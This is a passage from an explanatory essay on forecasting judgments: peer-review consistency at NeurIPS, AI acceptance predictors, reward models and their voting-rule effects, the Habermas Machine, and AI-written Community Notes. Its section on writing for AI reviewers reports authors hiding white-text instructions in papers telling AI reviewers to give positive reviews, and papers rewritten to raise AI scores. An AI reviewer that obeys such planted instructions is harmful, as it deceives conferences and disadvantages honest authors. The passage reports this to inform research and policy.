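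Lawyers have limited control over how many questions they get. Since 2021 the Court has given each justice a turn to ask more questions after a lawyer's regular time runs out. A justice who wants to make a point to a colleague can also do so while questioning either side.

Lawyers with weak cases have more questions to avoid, so avoiding them would shrink the difference between the two sides and make forecasts based on it less accurate. If every lawyer avoided the same number, the difference would not change and the forecasts would work as before. Imagine 100 petitioners. Half would have faced 25 more questions than their opponents and had a 52% chance of winning. The other half would have faced as many questions as their opponents and had a 63% chance. If the first group avoided all the extra questions, the question counts would no longer distinguish the two groups. The old equation would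 give every petitioner a 63% chance, although only 57 or 58 of the 100 would be likely to win.

A forecaster who refitted the equation to the new cases would give each petitioner a 57.5% chance of winning. The forecasts would be calibrated again, but they would no longer distinguish strong cases from weak ones. Someone who watched the hearings might still be able to tell them apart, perhaps from how the lawyers behaved.

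## Conference peer review: how often a committee agrees with itself

Forecasters can estimate the noise ceiling for conference peer review because the organisers of a machine learning conference have twice had two committees independently review the same papers.

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, which reject most submissions. Three or four reviewers usually score each paper and discuss it after reading the authors' reply. An area chair, a senior researcher who runs the discussion, then recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

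### The same papers, two committees

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014, as programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two groups, each of which reviewed all of those papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The groups disagreed on 25.9% of the papers. Before seeing the results, Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%.

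Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, which had grown to 9,122 submissions. The organisers didn't tell reviewers which papers had a second committee, but the submitting authors knew and were asked to answer each set of reviews separately.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
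| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of acceptances the other committee didn't share | 49% | 51% |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of submissions, and actual reviewing reduced that disagreement by only about a third.

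The 2021 figure has two weaknesses, which bias it in opposite directions. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers. Some authors also put more effort into defending the copy that was doing better. For 50 papers, they replied only to the reviewers who had given higher scores, which may have made the two committees disagree more.

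No conference seems to have repeated the experiment since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, names the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (November 2026) still bases its argument on them. The extra work is one likely reason. The 2021 experiment added about 10% to the reviewing workload, and conferences have grown a great deal. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), ICML, another large machine learning conference, received 24,661 submissions in 2026. Duplicating a tenth of them would require a second committee to review almost 2,500 papers.

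Huang estimated committee disagreement without having papers reviewed twice, using public scores from ICLR, which also publishes reviews of rejected papers. The method estimates how much reviewers differ on the same paper and then simulates two committees. It gives disagreement rates of 20% to 25% for 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. When Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper, but the actual rate was 26.6%. The simulated committees agreed more often than the real ones, so the ICLR estimates are probably also too low.

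### How accurate could a forecaster be?

Suppose every paper has a usual verdict, which most committees would reach, and each committee departs from it with probability e. Two committees disagree when exactly one of them departs from the usual verdict, so the share of papers they disagree on is

q = 2e(1 − e).

The best possible forecaster, who always names the usual verdict, is right with probability 1 − e. Solving for e gives

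e = (1 − √(1 − 2q)) / 2.

For the 2021 figure of q = 0.23, e is about 0.133, so the noise ceiling is 86.7%. Leaving out the withdrawn papers lowers it to 84.2%.

Real papers aren't all equally uncertain, and this lowers the ceiling on a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose 46% of papers are coin flips and every committee would agree on the rest. Two committees would disagree on half of the coin flips, which again gives 23% disagreement. But the forecaster can only guess on the coin flips and gets half wrong, so the ceiling is 77%.

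Any other mixture gives a ceiling between 77% and 86.7%. A paper with probability e of an unusual verdict contributes 2e(1 − e) to the disagreement rate. Because e is at most one half, this contribution is at least e, so the forecaster's average error can't exceed 23% and the ceiling can't fall below 77%. The contribution also grows more slowly as e approaches one half, so a mixture of clear and doubtful papers produces less disagreement than papers that all have the mixture's average e. The mixture therefore needs a higher average error to reach 23% disagreement, which puts its ceiling below 86.7%.

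The coin-flip version fits the 2021 counts surprisingly well. If 46% of the papers were coin flips and the rest were certain rejections, both committees would accept about 101 of the same papers, and they accepted 99. No paper would then have a better than even chance of acceptance, so even a perfect forecaster would do no better than always predicting rejection, which was right 77.3% of the time.

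There is a little evidence that some papers were clear acceptances. Six papers received a recommendation for a talk, the highest honour, from one committee, and the other committee accepted all six. If each of those decisions had been a coin flip, the chance of six acceptances would have been 1 in 64. However, papers recommended for a "spotlight", the next honour down, fared no better than ordinary acceptances, with the other committee rejecting 54% and 51% of them respectively.

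*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) assumes that papers' chances of acceptance vary smoothly between 0 and 1, following a beta distribution, and gets a ceiling of 83.3%. It combines the 23% disagreement rate with an acceptance rate of 26%. The duplicated papers' own acceptance rate was 22.7%, but using it barely changes the result. Because the shape of the distribution is an assumption, the ceiling is best treated as roughly 80% to 85%. Reward models face a similar limit, since human raters also disagree about which answers are better.

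A second committee falls well short of this ceiling. In 2021, it matched the first committee's decision on 77.0% of papers, slightly less often than always predicting rejection would have. Its verdict was still informative, since a paper had a 49% chance of acceptance if the other committee accepted it and a 15% chance otherwise. But both figures are below one half, so a forecaster who knew only that verdict would be right most often by always predicting rejection.

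Authors are even worse forecasters. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked them how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median answer was about 70%, but the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. Forecasting 70% for every paper would have given a Brier score of 0.39, compared with 0.19 for forecasting 26%.

### What reviewers' scores reveal

The noise ceiling applies to forecasts made before the conference has chosen the reviewers. Someone who has seen the reviews knows something about how this committee sees the paper, and can therefore forecast its decision more accurately than the ceiling allows.

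The AUC is a common measure of how well scores predict decisions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) ranked ICLR papers from 2019 and 2021 by their average score and got an AUC of about 0.955. Huang used the average score, the spread of the scores and the year, and got 0.933 for 28,476 papers from nine years.

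Much of this accuracy comes from easy cases. ICLR 2019 accepted all 43 papers with an average score of 7.5 or more, and only one of the 205 with an average of 4 or less. It accepted 39% of the other 1,169 papers, which made up 82% of the total.

The public scores are also a late signal. Reviewers can revise them after reading the authors' reply and one another's opinions, so the scores may already reflect the decision the committee is moving toward. ICLR 2026 gives a hint of how much this matters, because the discussion was cut short and reviewers couldn't raise their scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that average human scores predicted that year's decisions with an AUC of only 0.822. However, it covered only papers with at least one AI-written review, which had fewer human scores to average.

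Reviewers who discuss a paper together also tend to agree more than independent reviewers would. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer marks, about half the variation in a single reviewer's scores reflects the reviewers' shared view of a paper's quality, and the other half reflects the reviewer's own opinion. That split implies a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers. Averages of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, because averaging partly cancels out personal opinions. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with their estimate, but the shortfall from 0.75 suggests that agreement within a committee comes partly from its members influencing each other. That would also explain why Huang's simulated committees agreed too often.

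An accept-or-reject decision discards most of the detail in the scores. Reviewers rate papers that average 5.9 and 6.1 almost equally, but one may be accepted and the other rejected. In 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59, while their decisions correlated at only 0.35. In 2014 the correlations were 0.55 and 0.33.

Many of the split decisions were close. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down. If a weak acceptance counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a near miss as agreeing with an acceptance, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed each committee the other's reviews and got responses about 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought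 the other committee was right.

The committees would still have disagreed often if the threshold for acceptance had been higher or lower. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers recommended for talks and spotlights, the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three. If it had added all the near misses to the papers it accepted, the acceptance rate would have risen to 34%, and each committee would still have rejected 43% of the papers the other chose.

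### AI models that predict acceptance

A model that predicts acceptance has to work from the paper alone, as authors do. Many earlier tests made the prediction too easy. Konan and colleagues found that in one public dataset, every accepted paper listed its authors and almost no rejected paper did, because the accepted papers were final versions and the rejected ones were anonymous submissions. A model could score well by checking for names, without learning anything about research.

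Konan and colleagues removed such clues from about 25,000 ICLR papers and trained a small vision model, PaperScorer, to predict the final decisions from images of the pages. They tested it on papers from 2025 and 2026, half of them accepted, so always predicting rejection would be right 50% of the time. The figure below for a second committee is calculated from the NeurIPS 2021 results, weighting accepted and rejected papers equally.

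| Forecaster | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|
| Always reject | 50% |
| Simple features such as length and number of figures | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, reading the text | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reading page images | 66% |
| Second human committee | 67% |
| PaperScorer | 68% |
| Estimated noise ceiling | 80% |

PaperScorer appears to predict a committee's decisions about as well as another committee would. But the comparison favors the model, because Konan and colleagues trained it for an even mix of accepted and rejected papers, while the NeurIPS committees had to reject about three papers in four. A second committee's average scores, with a more lenient cut-off, would probably have predicted the first committee's decisions better than the second committee's actual decisions did.

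The model looks weaker when tested on ICLR papers at their real acceptance rate, where it was right 65.6% of the time. ICLR accepts roughly 30% of papers, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 70% of the time. The model predicts acceptance too often at this rate, and only 47% of its predicted acceptances were correct. Its probabilities are well calibrated once adjusted for the acceptance rate, so predicting acceptance only when the adjusted probability exceeds 50% should be at least as accurate as always predicting rejection.

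The 68% is also not quite a forecast, because the training data included other papers from the same years, while a forecaster in 2026 would have had only earlier decisions to learn from. When Konan and colleagues trained the model without any 2026 papers, its accuracy on that year's papers was about 63%, slightly below the 65% that GPT-5.5 reached with no special training. The lower accuracy may partly reflect ICLR's unusual review process that year.

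All the models were most accurate on papers that human reviewers rated very low and close to chance on mid-rated papers. A larger version of PaperScorer did no better than a smaller one. Both results would be expected if chance decides the outcome for many mid-rated papers, but the models also fall short of the estimated ceiling on accuracy, which suggests that a better forecaster could find something they miss.

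AI reviewers can match human scores closely without predicting decisions well. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared AI and human scores for 504 ICLR 2026 papers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.882 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the average of a paper's human reviewers, and 0.835 between a single human reviewer and the others. Yet the model's AUC for predicting acceptance was only 0.71. Scores near the average do well on this measure of agreement, so a reviewer could do well by giving every paper the same middling score, which would be useless for choosing papers.

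Baumann and colleagues also got an AUC of 0.71 using scores from AI-written reviews that people had submitted to ICLR 2026, compared with 0.822 using scores from human reviews. Only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-written, so most papers in the comparison probably had more human scores than AI scores. Averaging more scores reduces noise, which may account for part of the gap.

### Why conferences want AI reviewers

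The strongest reason to use AI reviewers is the shortage of human ones. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers for its 24,661 submissions, and each paper needs several reviews. An AI reviewer can read a paper in minutes and doesn't get tired.

AI comments can also be useful in peer review. Baumann and colleagues, who oppose automated reviewing, describe a trial at the AAAI conference in 2026 that gave authors AI reviews alongside human ones. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points they had not considered, but they also found that the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and contained technical errors. In a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, 27% of the reviewers who received AI comments on their review revised it.

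*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copied the design of the NeurIPS experiments with AI reviewers and reports that they are more reliable than human committees. If so, using them would make decisions less random and raise the noise ceiling. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. They add that some inconsistency may be useful, because it stops every committee from rejecting the same kind of paper.

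Baumann and colleagues had two AI models score 60 ICLR papers. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The models may agree because they detect something real that people miss, or because they share biases. If they share biases, a second model's score adds little information, as with the panels of AI judges whose nine votes held about as much information as two independent votes.

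Conferences have not settled on a policy for using AI in peer review. ICLR 2026 let reviewers use AI to write reviews, which NeurIPS had banned a year earlier. ICML 2026 let authors choose whether their reviewers could use AI to help understand papers and polish reviews. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed an experiment that randomly assigns volunteers to review a paper without AI, with a chatbot, or with a chatbot and more structured guidance. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which method produced them. The experiment will show whether AI help improves reviews, but not how often two committees would agree, because it doesn't have two committees decide on the same papers.

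### Writing for the AI reviewer

Some authors began to exploit AI reviewers before any conference had let AI make its decisions. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers posted online contained hidden instructions, such as a request to give only a positive review. The instructions were in white text or tiny type, which people would overlook but a language model would read. One author defended them as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI.

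An instruction hidden in a paper can raise an AI reviewer's score without changing what a human reader sees, so it is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart. It works only if a reviewer relies on AI, and conferences can search for it. According to Baumann and colleagues, most conferences now ban such instructions and desk-reject papers that contain them. ICML's 2026 rules, for example, allow authors to use AI for writing but forbid hidden instructions.

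ICML also penalized reviewers it flagged for breaking a no-AI rule they had agreed to. It marked the files it sent out so that it could detect when someone had given a paper to a language model, and it flagged about 1% of reviews. In response, it rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

Rewriting a paper to please an AI reviewer is much harder to ban. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source text of 60 ICLR papers and an AI review of each, and asked it to revise the papers, which cost about 25 cents per paper. Across four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. For comparison, human reviewers' average scores for accepted and rejected papers at ICLR 2026 differed by 1.44 points.

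The rewriting models couldn't run new experiments. They mostly changed the style, adding cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust", and some added interpretations that the results didn't support. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the higher scores reflect gaming, but they didn't ask people to score the new versions. Clearer writing is a real improvement, so human reviewers might have raised their scores too.

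Zhao and colleagues did ask people. They first had a language model search for a set of scoring criteria that predicted how often other researchers would cite a paper. A second search then revised each paper over up to 120 rounds to raise its score on those criteria, without changing the results. Three people with doctorates in the field, or working toward one, compared each original with its revision without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the revision for 287 of 364 papers, or 79%. The margin of error runs from about 74% to 83%. (Zhao and colleagues give a range that ends at 79.0%, which can't be right because that is the observed share.)

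Here, most readers also thought that optimizing a paper for an AI scorer had improved it. This doesn't contradict the concerns of Baumann and colleagues, because the two projects used different scoring criteria and rewriting methods. Readers compared only the original and final versions, so it's unclear whether the later rounds helped, and they might have liked a version from round 20 even more. They may also have missed mistakes that the revision introduced, a possibility that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out.

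A reviewer can also prefer one version of a paper to another and still reject both. The model may have improved the writing of a paper with a weak result, which a committee would still reject. Predicted scores rose by about three points for papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected, almost as much as for borderline papers, although neither group had new findings.

To test whether revising a paper improves its chance of acceptance, a conference could send the original to one committee and the revision to another, with the authors' permission. The committees would often disagree even about identical papers, so the test would need a few hundred papers to detect a rise in the acceptance rate from, say, 25% to 35%.

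## Reward models: predicting what human raters will approve

People can judge a few tens of thousands of a chatbot's answers, but training the chatbot requires judgments of far more. Its developer therefore pays raters to compare some answers and trains a reward model to predict how they would judge the rest. The raters are the committee, and their approval is the target judgment. Forecasting the Oscars doesn't change the films, but the developer uses the reward model's forecasts to train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

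### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 language model to imitate them. The model then produced several answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to train the language model further.

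A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, r. Given two answers, A and B, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the conditional logit from the Oscar forecasts applied to two nominees. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one the rater prefers. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if it leads by one point and an 88% chance if it leads by two.

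Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser),

which is small when the model expected the result. Suppose A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5, so the model gives A a 62% chance. If the rater picks B, the loss is −ln(0.38), or 0.97. The loss changes with each score at a rate of 0.62, the probability the model gave to the wrong result. A training step of half that size raises B by 0.31 and lowers A by 0.31. B now leads by 0.81 to 0.69, and the model gives it a 53% chance. If the rater had picked A, each score would have moved by only 0.19, because the result was less surprising.

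A real training step changes the two scores indirectly, by adjusting the weights of a neural network (InstructGPT's reward model had six billion). This also changes the scores of similar answers, which lets the model score answers nobody has rated but also means one rater's mistake can affect many scores.

The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. OpenAI solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Pairs from one person's ranking are highly correlated, so 36 of them contain much less information than 36 separate judgments.

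The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change any of the forecasts. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

A developer can use the scores without further training by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of answers. Alternatively, the developer can use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. OpenAI did this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

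### How well the scores predict raters

OpenAI tested whether the reward model had learned more than the tastes of the raters it was trained on by dividing the raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| InstructGPT measurement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Model predicts raters in its training groups | 72.4% |
| Model predicts raters in the group left out | 69.6% |
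| Two training raters agree | 72.6% |
| Two raters from a separately hired team agree | 77.3% |

Accuracy fell by only about three percentage points on unfamiliar raters, so most of what the model had learned was common to the whole team. But the fifth group was fairly similar to the others, since all the training raters had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The drop might be larger for the general public.

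The reward model was about as accurate as one rater would be at predicting another, but the noise ceiling may be higher than that. The same calculation as for peer review gives a ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%, so the model could have been almost at the ceiling or 11 points below it.

Some researchers treat agreement between raters as the ceiling on a model's accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and a model trained on their choices was right 65.7% of the time. The paper concludes that the model had closed most of the gap to the human limit. Its accuracy was about three quarters of the way from guessing (50%) to 71.4%, but the true ceiling could be as high as 83%, in which case it was less than halfway there.

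A forecaster who knew each rater's tastes could exceed the accuracy limit set by disagreement between raters, but would still be limited by each rater's own inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this inconsistency by asking ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so small a sample, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 78%. Because of the inconsistency, the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences. Those labels are more reliable, but predicting them is easier than predicting a typical rater's choice.

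Accuracy varies widely by reward model and by subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on 891 comparisons in which users had picked a clear winner between two chatbots' answers. A publicly available model picked the same winner as the user about 62% of the time, and a proprietary one about 75%. Both did best on mathematics, where the proprietary model reached 88%. Excluding ties probably raised these figures, because answers of similar quality are the hardest to tell apart.

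### Newer benchmarks

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most from real conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must give one correct answer a higher score than three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The best model at publication scored 84.1. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs of answers.

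The top model's scores ranged from 98 at spotting off-topic answers to 66 at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". The 66 is better than it sounds, because a model that picks the right answer out of four 66% of the time could still win 89% of the individual pairings, if it usually ranked only one wrong answer above the right one when it failed.

RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness. Its creators chose the right answers with software checks, votes among language models, AI judges and manual review, because they considered human preferences too subjective. A reward model can therefore do well on it and still be poor at predicting the choices of raters who like, for example, a confident tone.

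More recent benchmarks cover narrower kinds of judgment. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), for example, has 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions. Human reviewers agreed with each other about 80% of the time in a second round of checks on 5% of the pairs, or about 67. With so few pairs, that figure could easily be off by ten points.

### Does a better score make a better teacher?

Benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of how well a reward model performs in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between a model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87. This is unsurprising because the benchmark tests picking the best of four finished answers, which is very similar to picking the best of 16.

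Accuracy was a weaker guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark gave similar ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they and the language model had different base models. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

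Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement with another reward model, so these results don't directly show what people would have preferred. The results were similar when they used a GPT model as the judge.

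Shang and colleagues also explain mathematically why an error in the reward model can help. Suppose the best answer to a prompt deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the language model rarely produces the best answer. Accurate rewards first make the mediocre answer more common, because the model produces it much more often than the best one. Training can then stall for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves directly toward the best one. This helpful error lowers the reward model's accuracy, as do errors about answers the language model almost never gives, which have little effect on training.

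They proposed a revised measure that ignores errors in which the worse answer still scores below the language model's average answer. This measure usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were still weak.

A reward model can also choose correctly for bad reasons. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. Accuracy correlated only weakly with the results of training (0.37), while a score that also required sound reasoning correlated strongly (0.95). However, the accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that makes any relationship with accuracy hard to detect.

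Benchmarks can also lose value as developers compete on them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their models to that benchmark, because scores on its two versions matched less closely for outside models than for models Malik's team had trained. Benchmark accuracy is most useful for rejecting bad reward models, while choosing among good ones requires a trial run of the actual training.

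### Pooling raters builds in a voting rule

Bradley-Terry training assumes that all raters share one underlying ranking and depart from it at random. If raters really want different things, training still combines their preferences into a single score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it combines them by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

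Suppose 60 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and another 40 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins if the developer asks about every pair equally often.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A to B, 60 prefer A to C, and all 100 prefer B to C, so B has a higher average win rate than A (70% against 60%). Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these comparisons, with C's score set to 0, gives A a score of about 1.24 and B a score of about 1.55. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters will prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

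The reason is that the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Under the formula, an answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins in total, so the scores must rank answers by their actual total wins, even if that ranking gets some pairs wrong. In the example, ranking the answers B, A, C matches 67% of the raters' choices, while A, B, C would match 73%.

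B may still be the better choice. Every rater puts it first or second, while 40 of them put A last. The Academy's ranked ballot can favour a widely acceptable film over one with more first choices for a similar reason. It is harder to defend that the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer happened to include. If the developer had left out C and asked only about A and B, A would have scored higher.

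The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that pooling is harmless when the differences between raters behave like random noise that is equally large for every answer. The scores then rank the answers by their average value to the raters.

A reward model can score the more beneficial response lower when a minority of people care much more than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of users and each lose one point of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain ten. Including it raises the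 average benefit by 1.2 points, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. In the example with three answers, the supporters of A could claim to prefer C to B. If 21 of the 60 did this, B's average would drop to 0.595 and A would win. Paid contractors have little reason to misreport, but a developer that learns from its users' feedback might attract people who do.

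### Replies to the Borda result

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose modelling the spread of opinion. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, each answer has a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and A beats B with probability

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve suggests that raters disagree about the answer.

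They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models were not given the instruction behind each comparison. The test also included jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of the jailbreaks. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer did so on 32% when it judged answers by their average score, but on only 13% when it used the bottom 1% of the range. Its accuracy at predicting which harmless answers people found helpful was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

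Using the bottom of the range lets whoever dislikes an answer most veto it. That makes sense when they object because the answer is dangerous. It would not help the low-income students, because it would give even more weight to the high-income majority's dislike of the Pell Grant information.

Another reply is to predict each rater separately. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test from 2,830 questions, each with one answer that met the user's personal criteria and one written to ignore them. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model given no information about the user, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Five smaller reward models fine-tuned for the task, most using methods designed for personal preferences, were right 49% to 68% of the time.

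These results don't rule out modelling individuals successfully. The dataset has only one question per user, and some of the methods need several. Gemini's advantage may also come partly from recognising which answer is better in general. Human annotators rated the rejected answers about half a point less helpful than the chosen ones on a five-point scale, although Ma and colleagues intended the two to differ only in personal fit.

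A developer could also choose a different voting rule, such as one that picks the answer that beats every other answer head to head, which would be A in the example. Sometimes no such answer exists, because a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and another C to A, so the rule also needs a way to break cycles. Changing the rule can't remove the incentive to misreport either. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that with three or more possible winners, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any rule that doesn't use chance or leave the choice to one voter.

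No rule based only on comparisons would reliably protect the low-income students. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the highest average benefit, because a comparison doesn't record how much the rater cares. Asking people to rate the strength of their preferences would supply this information, but they could exaggerate.

### The Habermas Machine

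In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the Habermas Machine, a system that writes a statement that a small group with differing political views might endorse. They modelled individuals and chose the voting rule deliberately.

Each member first writes a personal opinion on a question. A language model drafts possible group statements, and a reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that selects the option that beats all the others head to head, if there is one. In the example with three answers, it would choose A, not B. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms to produce a revised version.

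More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together after the discussion. The preference is modest, but it is stronger evidence than the reward model's own scores would be, because it comes from the people whose approval the system was designed to predict.

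Predicting each person's ranking separately lets the designers see whom a statement is likely to leave out, but the predictions may be less accurate for some people than for others. If the reward model underestimates how strongly people with unusual opinions object, it will make the same mistake for all of them, and the mistaken rankings will count in the vote as if those people had given them.

### AI-written Community Notes

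Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write short corrections or added context for misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X displays it only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. The algorithm predicts each rating as

average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

It estimates all of these quantities from past ratings, and a note's helpfulness term has to pass a threshold. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. All the left-leaning raters and none of the right-leaning ones approve of the first note, so it gets 80% approval. The second gets 70% from each group. The formula attributes much of the first note's support to its viewpoint. For a rater midway between the groups, it would predict about 50% approval for the first note and 70% for the second, so the second ranks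 higher.

Most proposed notes never reach the threshold. *Supernotes* (2024) reports that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note display none. Its system uses a language model to combine the existing notes on a post into one neutral note of at most 280 characters, without adding facts. The model writes many candidates and checks them against principles of good fact-checking. A second model, trained on millions of past ratings, then simulates how a varied group of raters would respond and selects the candidate with the best predicted result.

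The researchers showed people these notes for 100 posts alongside the best existing note, and the participants preferred the new one 75% of the time. The participants also found the new notes more helpful than ordinary AI summaries, which suggests that selecting for predicted approval made the notes more helpful than good writing alone would have. But the participants were volunteers in an experiment, not the raters who decide what X displays.

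In July 2025 X began letting outside developers' AI systems propose notes, while human raters continued to decide which ones appear. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared ratings of AI-written and human-written notes. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI-written notes more favourably. The difference was largest among neutral raters and smallest among right-leaning ones. The AI-written notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

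These ratings come from the people who make the decision, so they are good evidence that AI can write notes that win broad approval. But a calm tone may win approval from all sides whether or not the facts are right, and a system that selects notes for predicted approval could learn to rely on that tone.

### Panels of AI judges

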